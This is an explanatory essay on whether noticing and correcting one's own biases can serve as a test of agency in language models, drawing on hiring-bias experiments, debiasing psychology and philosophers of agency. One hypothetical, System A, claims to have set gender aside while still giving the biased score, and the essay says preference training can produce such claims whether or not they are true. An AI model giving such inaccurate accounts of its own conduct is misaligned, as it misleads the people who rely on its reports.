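# Noticing and Correcting One's Own Biases as a Test of Agency in AI Systems

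## What the question asks

People can sometimes notice that something irrelevant has swayed their judgement, and change the judgement for that reason. A manager who realises that she marked an applicant up for attending her own university can mark the application again. Some philosophers treat this ability as a mark of agency, broadly the capacity to act. The idea can now be applied to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can write fluently about bias, including their own, whether or not anything inside them has changed. Whether noticing and correcting one's own biases is a meaningful test of agency for such systems depends partly on what the words mean and partly on how the models work.

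### Four hiring systems

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to score job applications out of 100, and it gives one candidate 70. The employer then removes every sign of the candidate's gender from the file, changes nothing else, and runs the same system again. This time it gives 64. The system is supposed to follow the employer's rules, which give gender no weight, so the 6-point gap is the size of the bias. The score of 64 is the *blinded baseline*, the judgement the same system gives without the biasing information.

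Now suppose four versions of this system each have the same 6-point bias. The employer shows each version the full file, including gender, and asks for a score free of gender bias.

- System A writes that it has guarded against gender bias. It still gives 70.
- System B gives 58. It has moved in the right direction and gone 6 points too far, so gender now costs the candidate as much as it used to add.
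- System C gives 64. It follows a fixed rule, which is to subtract 6.
- System D also gives 64. The employer's engineers then alter C and D so that gender adds 10 points instead of 6, which would put an uncorrected score at 74. System C subtracts its usual 6 and gives 68. System D gives 64 again.

The numbers are invented, but the set-up is close to real experiments. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under twelve male and twelve female names. Résumés with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore the name and gender completely made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect.

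Such a bias can favor either gender. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five other models to estimate salaries for matched résumés, and the estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. Their experiment also shows that "removing gender" takes some care. The male and female versions differed not only in name, title and pronouns but also in wording, so a man might be "decisive" where a woman was "empathetic". Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the adjectives and similar phrases accounted for the rest. An employer who deleted only the names from those résumés would still have had a partly biased baseline.

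Nobody can run this comparison on a single human decision, because the manager cannot un-know what she has read, but it is easy to run on a language model. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, ran it on 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They gave two models each decision in eight versions, covering two genders and four races, and in a blinded version that omitted race and gender and used "they" as the pronoun. The difference between a model's answer and its blinded answer showed the size and direction of the bias in each case. They also found real counterparts of System B. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 leaned towards male applicants of every race. When the researchers asked it to estimate what it would have decided without knowing race or gender,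 it leaned against male applicants, and by a wider margin.

### Bias, error and noticing

A *bias*, as used here, is a systematic effect on a judgement of a factor that the judge's own standards treat as irrelevant. A judgement can also be wrong for other reasons. If the candidate actually deserves a 50, the blinded baseline of 64 is a bad score, but not because of gender. Random scatter is not bias either. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call it "noise". A passage from their book, reprinted in Maria Shriver's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrates the difference with target shooting: one team's shots land systematically off target, while another's spread widely around the bull's-eye. If the hiring system's scores varied by 6 points from one run to the next, a single pair of 70 and 64 would not establish a bias, and the employer would have to repeat the comparison many times.

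Being systematic is not enough to make an error a bias either, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Bias*, by the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Kelly's account, a leading one, defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. The review describes a basketball referee who always makes the same wrong call when a defender steps into an attacker's path, and who does it to both teams equally often. He departs from the rules systematically, yet it seems odd to call him biased rather than bad at the job. He is not biased under the definition used here, since which team a player belongs to has no effect on his calls.

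The phrase "the judge's own standards" also matters, because some biases need correcting only by other people's standards. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) imagines three evaluators who each reject Mary's application to study mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought. Ms. O sincerely believes in equality but finds that Mary seems less suitable. The third is a program that learned from the records of past students, where most of the successful students were men. Johnson counts all three as biased, as many people would. But Mr. T considers gender relevant, so by his own standards he has nothing to correct. Ms. O is the case that matters for self-correction, because her judgment conflicts with her belief in equality. The program is harder to classify, because we must first decide whether it has standards of its own or only those its makers gave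 it.

To *notice* a bias is to detect that an irrelevant factor is affecting one's own judgement. This is different from knowing that judgements of that kind are often biased. A manager may have read a lot of research on discrimination in hiring and still fail to see that it has affected the score she just gave a candidate. Noticing therefore requires *self-monitoring*, which is tracking one's own states or processes rather than the outside world.

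To *correct* a bias is to bring the judgement back to the blinded baseline, or at least nearer to it. This is *self-correction* only when self-monitoring causes the change. System C corrects a bias of 6 points, but it needs to track only the file it is given. Whoever wrote its rule noticed the bias. Similarly, when Hoffstedde's team removed the names from the résumés, the researchers made the correction, not the models. System D's scores fit self-correction much better, but they would also fit a hidden filter that deletes gender from every file before scoring, so the scores alone are not enough to establish how D produces them.

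System A offers a *self-report*, which is whatever a person or system says about its own states or reasons. A self-report can be true, false, or true by luck. Psychologists call a sincere or fluent explanation of one's own behaviour *confabulation* when it does not reflect the behaviour's actual cause, and System A's paragraph may be an instance. A system can also correct itself without giving a self-report, since nothing in the example requires System D to describe what it is doing.

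Researchers often study these abilities as metacognition, which in psychology means monitoring one's own thinking and using the results to control it. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of the term for language models. They noted that many papers apply it to any procedure in which a model rereads and revises its answer. Systems B, C and D might all qualify under that usage.

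### What "agency" and "test" can mean

"Agency" has a weak sense and a strong one. The weak sense, *minimal agency*, is pursuing goals by acting on the world in ways that adjust to circumstances. A dog that finds its way round a fence to reach a ball has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, Barandiaran and colleagues also require that an agent maintain itself through metabolism, which includes bacteria but excludes all current machines. Without that requirement, machines could qualify, and *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that artificial systems which learn from reward already satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency.

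*Reflective agency* means assessing one's beliefs and motives against standards one accepts, and changing those that fall short. The idea owes much to Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring about which of their desires move them. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) uses the term similarly, for the ability to have desires about one's desires.

Software engineers use "agent" to mean a program that carries out tasks with some independence, often by using other programs as tools. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns that this differs from the philosophical notion, which concerns intention and the mental causes of action. A product can therefore be "agentic" in the engineers' sense without being an agent in the philosophical sense.

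"Test" is ambiguous as well. Someone who proposes self-correction as a test of agency might mean any of these:

- It is a *necessary condition*: nothing that lacks it is an agent.
- It is a *sufficient condition*: whatever has it is an agent, though there may be agents without it.
- It is a *piece of evidence*: finding it should make us more confident that we are dealing with an agent, by an amount that depends on how often things that are not agents would show the same behaviour.

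The debate over the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a typed conversation, shows how much this matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* sorts objections by the kind of claim they attack. Some critics say that an intelligent creature with an alien way of life might fail, which matters only if passing is necessary for intelligence. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a perfect conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could type. This example counts only against the claim that passing is sufficient. Turing's own intention is also disputed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes him to have offered a sufficient condition, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads his original proposal as probabilistic, with success in many long conversations with skilled questioners being strong evidence of intelligence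 and one lucky pass being very weak evidence.

Self-correction, too, can be treated as necessary for agency, sufficient for it, or evidence of it. The dog at the fence presumably never examines its biases, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks self-correction is necessary for minimal agency, but not for someone who thinks it is sufficient. System C is a problem for anyone who would accept a single corrected score as sufficient. Someone who treats the score as evidence can admit that fixed rules sometimes produce it and ask for a harder trial, such as the change from 6 points to 10.

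A system that corrects its own bias by a standard it accepts is exercising reflective agency more or less by definition. The open questions are whether a given system does this and whether the standard is in any sense its own. So two people may not disagree when one calls self-correction a hopeless test and the other calls it an excellent one. The first may mean that agency doesn't require self-correction, since dogs are agents without it, and the second that self-correction is evidence of the reflective agency people have.

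### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple units whose connections each carry a numerical weight. It handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the network takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for each possible next one:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

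After "To be or not to", a language model might give "be" the highest probability. The model picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and uses the longer text to pick the next one. When a hiring model gives a score of 70 and then explains it, it generates the explanation the same way, continuing a text that already contains the 70.

A language model computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, between its input and its output. These are the nearest thing it has to internal states that someone can inspect. Researchers often train a simple program, called a probe, to read a piece of information from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers erase it from the activations and see whether the model starts choosing the wrong verb forms. The same approach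 could in principle show whether a hiring model's activations contain the candidate's gender and whether the score depends on it.

Activations also matter for self-report. A mechanism called attention lets the network use information computed for other tokens when it processes a given token. A sentence written after the score could therefore draw on the computation that led to the 70, not just on the printed number, although the mechanism alone does not show that this happens.

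Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a *chain of thought*, helps them solve problems that take many steps. Millière and Buckner caution against treating it as a record of how the model reached its answer, because experiments have found that whether the written steps are logically valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right.

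Developers train these models in stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text from websites, books and other sources, which will include a great deal of writing about prejudice, fairness and trying to be objective. The resulting model continues text plausibly but cannot reliably hold a conversation. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations, and then on people's rankings of its replies, to make the kinds of replies people favour more likely.

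This second stage also shapes what a model writes about itself. If the people ranking replies prefer one that contains "I have set the candidate's gender aside", training will make that sentence more common, but it may or may not change the score. System A could have been trained this way, and its paragraph would look the same whether or not it was true.

### The disputed facts

Much of the disagreement about language models depends on three questions that experiments can address. One is whether models notice what influences them. For example, when gender has raised a score that a model gave, does the model mention gender among its reasons, either in its chain of thought or afterwards?

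Another question is whether models have access to their own internal states. A model might correctly report a bias using only the file, the score and common knowledge about hiring, all of which an outsider could use just as well. The stronger possibility is that it has *privileged access*, meaning information about its own states that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs would lack.

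The last question is whether models can correct a bias once they know of it. A model that can do this returns to the blinded baseline without overshooting it the way System B does, even when the size of the bias changes, as it does with System D.

Settling one of these points does not settle the others. A model might name the factor that swayed it but be unable to undo the effect, or it might return to the baseline every time but give a false account of how it did so.

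## How people notice and correct their own biases

A test of agency that most people would fail is probably flawed, so it helps to know how well people correct their own biases. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s and found that people can do it, but only when several conditions are met.

The best-known account comes from the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke. In 1994 they introduced the term *mental contamination* for unwanted judgements, feelings or behaviour that result from mental processes a person is unaware of or cannot control. Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke (2002), in *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem*, give the example of Ms. Green, a partner in a law firm, who interviews a young African-American lawyer called Mr. Jones. She finds him arrogant and not brilliant enough, and argues against hiring him, but she wonders whether his race affected her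 impression. On Wilson and Brekke's account, she can remove the bias only if she meets four conditions:

1. She is aware of the unwanted influence.
2. She wants to correct it.
3. She knows its direction and size.
4. She is able to adjust her judgement accordingly.

### Awareness and motivation

Ms. Green has only a suspicion. She knows what her impression is, but not how she formed it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that this is normal. In one of their experiments, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the experimenter suggested it.

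Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their choices often just name a cause that seems plausible. When outsiders were asked to guess what would influence people in such experiments, their guesses closely resembled the participants' own explanations, so the participants showed no sign of privileged access to the causes of their choices. People can still be right about their reasons without having observed the cause at work, because a plausible cause is often the real one.

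Someone who is aware of a bias may still not want to correct it. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) demonstrated this by accident, because of a football match. Participants, who were students at Ohio State University, read a speech in favour of new final-year exams. The speaker had either praised Ohio State students or compared them unfavourably with students at the rival University of Michigan. Some participants also read an instruction not to let their feelings about the speaker influence their opinion of the exams. About midway through the experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State.

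Before the match, students said they had tried to ignore their feelings about the speaker, and those given the instruction said they had tried harder (8.2 on an 11-point scale, against 6.9 without it). After the match, the ratings were 5.1 with the instruction and 4.8 without it, and the instruction made no difference to students' opinions of the exams. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for a strong dislike, particularly if they think it is justified.

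Pointing out a bias can also backfire, because people find it threatening to learn that they have acted in a biased way and often become defensive (Vitriol and Moskowitz, 2021). In four experiments with more than 2,500 participants, Vitriol and Moskowitz reduced this defensiveness by presenting bias as less blameworthy and easier to control. Participants also became more aware of bias, and the effect was still there about six months later.

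### Knowing how much to correct

Suppose Ms. Green is now convinced that race affected her judgement and wants to correct it. She still has to decide how far to revise her opinion of Mr. Jones, and she cannot see how large the effect was. According to the *flexible correction model*, which Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed in the 1990s, people in her position rely on their own theory of the bias. If they overestimate the bias, they overcorrect. If they are wrong about its direction, they make it worse, and if there was no bias, their correction creates one.

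The Ohio State students who took part before the match did the last of these. Some had little reason to think hard about the speech, because the exams were ten years away, and they also had to memorise a seven-digit number. Without the instruction to be unbiased, these students favoured the exams much more when they liked the speaker (an average of 12.1 on a scale from −16 to 16) than when they disliked him (6.0). Others believed that the exams would start the next year and could give the speech their full attention. Without the instruction, liking or disliking the speaker hardly affected their views (9.0 against 8.4). Yet the instruction shifted both groups in much the same way. The attentive students had almost no bias to remove, so they ended up more persuaded by a speaker they disliked than by one they liked. These figures are rough, with only 56 students in eight conditions, but an earlier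 experiment with 120 students also found that the instruction eliminated the speaker's effect and slightly reversed it.

The attentive students' response to the instruction also suggests that they had not been correcting for the speaker until then. They had avoided the bias by concentrating on the arguments. So an unbiased judgement is not in itself evidence that someone has noticed and corrected a bias.

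An often-cited example of overshooting comes from research on priming, in which an idea that has recently come to mind colours a later judgement. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, recruited 83 students for what looked like a series of unrelated tasks. In the first, the students classified tones as high or low and wrote down words that they heard. For some students these included synonyms of "helpful", and for others synonyms of "dishonourable". Later they all heard about Thomas, who gives exam questions to a friend in danger of failing, and rated how likeable he was. About half of the students had first answered some questions about the tone task, which reminded them of the words without suggesting that the words might influence them. Their average ratings, on a nine-point scale where higher means more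 likeable, were:

| | After "helpful" words | After "dishonourable" words |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| Reminder | 5.60 | 6.95 |

The students' ratings moved towards the words they had heard when they got no reminder, and slightly further in the opposite direction when they got one. Strack and colleagues had not predicted this reversal, and it did not appear when the students described Thomas in their own words. Priming research also has a poor replication record. In 2018 a large group of laboratories repeated one of the classic experiments that this study built on and found almost no effect. The reversal is best treated as an illustration of overshooting, not as strong evidence of how common overshooting is.

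Similar reversals have occurred outside priming, however. Strack's team describe a mock trial in which some jurors saw incriminating evidence and then learned it was invalid. These jurors judged the defendant *less* guilty than jurors who had never seen it.

Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias*, reviewed studies that warned people about a bias or drew their attention to it. Some studies found that awareness removed the bias, while others found that people corrected too little, too much, or not at all.

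### Making the adjustment

Strack's team distinguish two ways of correcting a judgement. One is to *recompute* it by setting the suspect information aside and judging again from the rest. This works only if the suspect information hasn't affected the rest. Ms. Green could reread Mr. Jones's written work, but his race may already have influenced her memory of the interview. The other way is to *adjust* the judgement in the opposite direction to the supposed bias, for instance by adding two points to his score.

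The two methods should have different side effects. If Ms. Green recomputes, she forms a new impression of Mr. Jones, and her other judgements of him should improve too. If she only adjusts his score, she will still think of him as arrogant, and that may affect which clients she lets him meet. Strack's team had only preliminary evidence for this prediction. Their own experiment was inconclusive, since the reminded students' descriptions of Thomas showed neither the original bias nor its reversal.

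Recomputing a judgment is hard partly because people lose track of where their knowledge came from. *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias* (Marks and Arkes, 2010) reports eight experiments in which participants were told to disregard certain information. Their success depended on whether they confused the source of that information with the source of other things they knew.

Petty's team point out that correcting a bias can become automatic with practice, and that even someone making a new correction may be unable to describe the process. So a test of self-correction shouldn't require an accurate description of the process, at least for people.

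### The bias blind spot

People tend to think they are less biased than others, even though someone who cannot observe their own biases could still reason that they are probably about as biased as everyone else. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions used neutral words like "tendency". On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and that of the average American at 6.75.

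When 30 students at an elite university compared themselves with their classmates, they still rated themselves less biased (5.05 against 5.85), though the gap was smaller than in the comparison with Americans in general. A belief that they reason better than most Americans therefore does not seem to fully explain the students' ratings. Similarly, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport thought themselves less biased than the other travellers there. The students did not claim to be better than their classmates about procrastinating, fearing public speaking or underestimating how long their work would take. Pronin and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is for people to miss these failings in themselves.

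Participants who had rated themselves better than average read an explanation of how people's tendency to do so might have affected their ratings. They still insisted that the ratings were accurate.

*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 661 American adults about 14 biases and subtracted each person's average self-rating from their average rating of other Americans. About 85% rated themselves less biased than others by a margin that was at least close to statistical significance. Only one person rated themselves more biased by a significant margin, and the remaining 15% or so saw no clear difference. This finding is a little weaker than the claim that almost nobody is free of the blind spot, which appeared in a university press release titled *Researchers Find Everyone Has a Bias Blind Spot* (Rea, 2015). The release reported that only one of the 661 claimed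 to be more biased than average.

Someone who claims to be less biased than average could be right, because some people are. But Scopelliti and colleagues found no significant correlation between the size of people's bias blind spot and any of six measures of decision-making skill, so a claim to be unusually unbiased is weak evidence of how well someone makes decisions.

Intelligence does not seem to help much either. Scopelliti's team found only weak correlations between the bias blind spot and measures of thinking ability and style, some positive and some negative. Mandel, Collins and colleagues gave reasoning tests to 1,057 people in two experiments, reported in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022). In both, people with higher scores had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The high scorers might really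 have been less biased, so the researchers also measured several biases directly. Differences in actual bias did not explain the result.

### Why people miss their own biases

The usual explanation is that people use different evidence for themselves and for others. They judge others by their behavior, but judge themselves by looking inward, where they find no trace of bias and conclude that there is none. Erin McCormick, one of Scopelliti's co-authors, gives the example of doctors who accept gifts from drug companies. A doctor who doesn't remember a gift affecting a prescription may deny that it did, while agreeing that gifts unconsciously influence other doctors. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, such influence leaves no trace that introspection can detect, so the doctor was unlikely to find any.

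The direct evidence for this explanation is weaker than its popularity suggests. In 2007 Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler found that people reported relying more on introspection when judging themselves and more on general behaviour when judging others. Mandel and colleagues reproduced only part of this result. Their participants reported relying more on behaviour in both cases, though the difference was smaller when they judged themselves. Differences in how much participants favoured introspection when judging themselves explained only about 1% of the variation in their blind spots.

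Mandel's team prefer a more mundane explanation. Participants in the surveys read that people in general show a certain bias, and then answer a question about the average respondent. Those who give a high rating are just agreeing with what they have read, but they have read nothing about themselves in particular. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated other people above the middle of the scale, while only 50% rated themselves above it.

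This may account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. It does not readily explain why Pronin's students saw themselves as no less prone to procrastination than their classmates. Nor does it explain a later experiment by Scopelliti's team, in which people estimated the weights of household objects and could then revise their estimates after seeing someone else's. People with larger blind spots relied less on the other person's estimate, even though the task included no questions about bias.

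### Training and outside aids

Training can help people notice biases without a reminder. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), 290 graduate students had a single training session on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Some had the session before working on a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and others had it afterwards. Nobody told them that the case had anything to do with bias. Those trained beforehand were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, which confirmed the initial hypothesis.

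Results in medicine are more mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes diagnosing bipolar disorder in children from written cases. In another study, training medical students to stop and reason analytically at error-prone moments did not reduce their errors, but a mnemonic checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in case scenarios. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, judges that research on training is mixed but tends to show a benefit.

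Wilson and Brekke's conditions suggest why the results vary. A course may explain a bias to people who don't think they need the lesson, and Scopelliti's team found that people with large blind spots benefited least from training. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* (2022) similarly argues that a bias can go uncorrected if people lack motivation, awareness or skill.

Blinding keeps the biasing information from judges, so they don't have to notice a bias, want to correct it or estimate its size. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, studied a computer science conference that assigned each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers by famous authors and by 2.10 for papers from leading companies.

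### What a fair test could ask

These studies mostly compare group averages, so they don't show how often a given person succeeds. Still, if a test required people to correct their biases reliably and without help, most people would probably fail it most of the time. Such a test would also imply that the Ohio State students had less agency after their team lost to Michigan. A more sensible test would check for the *capacity* to correct biases, meaning the ability to do so in reasonably favourable conditions. Its designers would have to specify in advance what those conditions are and how many successes are enough, because otherwise any failure could be blamed on bad conditions.

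The test must also specify which outside aids count, because they leave different amounts for the person to do. The instruction in the Ohio State experiment pointed out a possible bias but left the students to work out its direction and size. A language model told to ignore gender gets the same kind of help. Training provides more of the theory in advance but still leaves people to recognise when to use it, while blinding can leave them nothing to do.

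It also matters who decided to use the aid. Suppose one manager realises that she favours graduates of her own university and asks a colleague to delete university names from all future applications. Another receives applications without university names because of company policy. The two may produce identical shortlists, but only the first has noticed her own bias and acted on it.

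## The view that agents are those who can correct themselves

Several philosophers think the difference between the two managers with identical shortlists is central to what an agent is, though they don't all mean the same thing by this. None of them was thinking of hiring software, but in January 2026 Brendan Fleig-Goldstein, a philosopher at Brown University, drew on this tradition to propose a test that someone could run on a machine.

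### Desires and reasons

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt distinguished two kinds of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College course page, he says that members of some other species have motives, make choices and even appear to deliberate, but he thinks only humans have second-order desires. He calls a creature a "wanton" if it has desires but no wish about which of them should move it to act.

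A wanton can be clever, so a wanton manager who wanted good staff might well get rid of her preference for graduates of her own university if it made her miss good candidates. She would do so only because the preference got in the way of what she wanted. A person in Frankfurt's sense could also mind being moved by the preference, regardless of its effect on her hiring. So on his view, noticing a bias can be more than a useful skill.

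Frankfurt was writing about desires, so applying his account to a biased score extends it. He also did not make self-correction a condition of blame. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan points out that Frankfurt ties moral responsibility to free action, meaning doing what one wants, and reserves free will for acting in line with one's reflective desires. A manager who never examines her favouritism could therefore lack a kind of freedom and still be to blame for the shortlist. T. M. Scanlon notices a later shift in Frankfurt's articles, from what makes people open to moral appraisal towards an ideal of psychic health. If self-correction is closer to an ideal, failing at it counts less against someone's being an agent.

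Christine Korsgaard's version covers beliefs as well as desires, and it comes nearest to describing what happens when someone notices a bias. In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard (2009) uses "ground" to mean the representation that causes an animal's action. A rabbit sees a fox as something to run from, and runs. People are aware of their perceptions, as animals are, but also of "the way in which they tend to operate on us". This awareness creates what she calls reflective distance. Once the manager realises that the name of her old university is making her favour a candidate, she has to decide whether it is a reason to score him higher. It becomes her reason if she endorses it, and otherwise she has to find another basis for the score.

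So for Korsgaard, noticing a bias is an ordinary use of reason in an awkward case. Noticing it also affects whether the resulting judgement is the person's own. She thinks an action is a person's own only if it comes from the person as a whole, unlike a muscle twitch or a slip on the ice. A judgement swayed by an unnoticed bias seems rather like the slip, so it may not be fully the person's own.

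People often don't know what is influencing them, like the shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings. Korsgaard can accept this, since *The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard, 1992) denies that introspection gives us certain knowledge of our own minds. She claims that human minds are built so that we *can* question an impulse, and the shoppers could have done so if someone had convinced them that the impulse was there.

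She also thinks that nobody with such a mind can opt out. Someone who follows every passing desire is treating "I want it now" as a reason, which commits them to a principle, so a human being cannot be a wanton, even if they behave like one. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) uses the term "normative self-government" for the capacity to be moved by the thought that one ought to do something, which she believes non-rational animals lack.

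### Rules and commitments

In *The self-regulating mind*, Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit (2002) distinguish systems by how they meet the constraints on having a mind. Anything with a mind has to represent its surroundings and pursue its goals in ways that fit those representations, at least in favourable conditions. A system may satisfy these constraints simply because its parts work that way. It may also be able to represent the constraints *as* constraints and regulate its own performance to satisfy them more often. McGeer and Pettit argue that human minds have this further ability.

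A hiring program with a filter that deletes gender complies with a rule against gender bias by design. A person who happens not to have the bias also complies. A manager, by contrast, regulates herself when she attends to what she believes about a candidate, asks whether the evidence supports it and checks again. The filter may well be more accurate than she is, but she can find out that she is breaking the rule and do something about it, including in cases no designer foresaw.

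Reaching the right conclusion is only part of correcting oneself. Ms. O, the evaluator who finds Mary less suitable for mathematics, sincerely believes that women are men's equals but is not yet disposed to treat them that way. In *Mental Agency as Self-Regulation*, de Bruin, Jongepier and Strijbos (2015) build on McGeer's work to argue that her statement of what she believes carries authority only if she takes steps to live up to it. They add that such self-regulation is often indirect and unconscious, and often involves other people. On their view, a manager who gets a colleague to delete university names is still exercising her own agency.

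For Akeel Bilgrami, being ready to correct oneself is part of having a belief. He notes that "a desire to smoke" can mean either an urge, which is a disposition, or a view about what one ought to do, which he calls a *commitment*. If somebody never acts on a supposed urge, even in suitable conditions, we should doubt that the urge exists. A commitment can survive frequent failure, but Bilgrami (2010) says in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* that it requires the person to be prepared to accept criticism for falling short and to try to do better, perhaps by cultivating the dispositions she lacks.

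Bilgrami's main example is a woman who says she believes her health is fine, while everyone around her can see that she is anxious about it. Bilgrami thinks she does believe it, as a commitment, and also has a contrary belief that she is unaware of. We can understand Ms. O in the same way. Her low opinion of Mary doesn't show that she lacks a belief in equality, provided she would accept criticism if someone showed her the pattern in her decisions, and would then try to change it.

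On Bilgrami's view, a creature that could never notice its own lapses could have habits but no commitments. He thinks that beliefs and desires, in the sense that matters for agency, are commitments, so the creature would have no beliefs or desires in that sense. This is the most ambitious of the four accounts and probably the easiest to resist, because many philosophers are content to treat beliefs as dispositions. Bilgrami separately argues against them that someone can have every disposition to do a thing and still sensibly ask whether she ought to do it.

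Bilgrami also argues that only the same readiness to accept criticism and do better could establish that someone sincerely avows a commitment. System A, for example, wrote that it had guarded against gender bias and then gave the biased score of 70. On his account, neither the statement nor the score is enough to tell whether System A was sincere. One would have to show it the blinded score of 64 and see how it responded.

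### Turning the view into a test

A language model can easily write "I accept the criticism," so an examiner needs evidence beyond its words. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, looks for that evidence in how a system copes when its circumstances change. He asks which systems could be responsible, in the sense of being fit for praise and blame, and says he has a demanding kind of agency in mind. He wants a condition that engineers can check without first finding out what a system believes or desires, because he expects reading beliefs out of a neural network to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

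He begins with *resource-rationality*, which is doing the best one can within one's limits. Whether a strategy is resource-rational depends on the goal (G), the environment (E) and the system's constraints (C). If S(C) stands for all the strategies open to systems with those constraints, then:

s is resource-rational if s is in S(C), and no other strategy in S(C) does better at G in E.

A rule of thumb for choosing chess moves may be the best available to a program that can look five moves ahead but a poor choice for one that can look fifty moves ahead.

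Fleig-Goldstein counts as a constraint any material fact about a system that impedes its performance, from the number of layers in a neural network to a person's hunger. This is so broad that everything is resource-rational relative to some set of constraints. A dreadful chess player is doing as well as anything could with all of that player's limitations. What he wants to know is which limitations those are, and what happens when they change. He defines two capacities:

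- A system has an *unbounded meta-reflective capacity* if it stays resource-rational when someone intervenes on any of its constraints.
- It has a *bounded meta-reflective capacity* if it stays resource-rational when someone intervenes on some subset of them.

To test for this, an experimenter chooses a goal and a task, adds or removes a constraint, and checks whether the system switches to the strategy that is best under the new conditions. A chess program fails the test if it becomes able to look further ahead but keeps using a rule that no longer suits it. It also fails if it loses some memory and breaks down when a simpler method would still have worked.

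Steady performance after a change is evidence of adaptation only if the system had to compensate for the change. A student who does equally well on a test when given 45 minutes instead of an hour has adapted, but doing equally well after the teacher switches to coloured paper is no evidence of that. Fleig-Goldstein therefore looks for signs of compensation, such as a new tactic, a longer computing time, or a drop in performance when the experimenter makes the conditions harder. He also counts it as evidence if similar systems do worse under the same conditions.

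Fleig-Goldstein's central claim is that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has a meta-reflective capacity towards that goal. A system with this capacity persists when the goal gets harder and improves when the goal gets easier, which is roughly how Bilgrami's readiness to do better would look from the outside. A system without it gives up at the first difficulty, and he thinks such a system has at most a "flimsy aspiration".

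### The vegans and the hiring systems

Commitments vary in strength, and Fleig-Goldstein illustrates this with three people who avoid animal products. One of them gives in when she is very hungry and there is nothing else to eat, or when refusing would be rude. Another holds out in those situations and cracks only when starving on a desert island. The third would rather die. For each of them we can list the conditions under which the commitment fails:

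- first vegan: {hunger, politeness, starvation}
- second vegan: {starvation}
- third vegan: { }

One commitment is stronger than another if its list is a proper subset of the other's, meaning that the other list has everything on it and at least one more item. The third vegan's commitment is therefore the strongest and the first's the weakest. Some pairs can't be ranked, because neither list contains the other, as when one person eats meat only when a restaurant has nothing else and another only to avoid awkwardness. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a *partial order*. Fleig-Goldstein prefers it to counting failures because he sees no general way to weigh one kind of difficulty against another.

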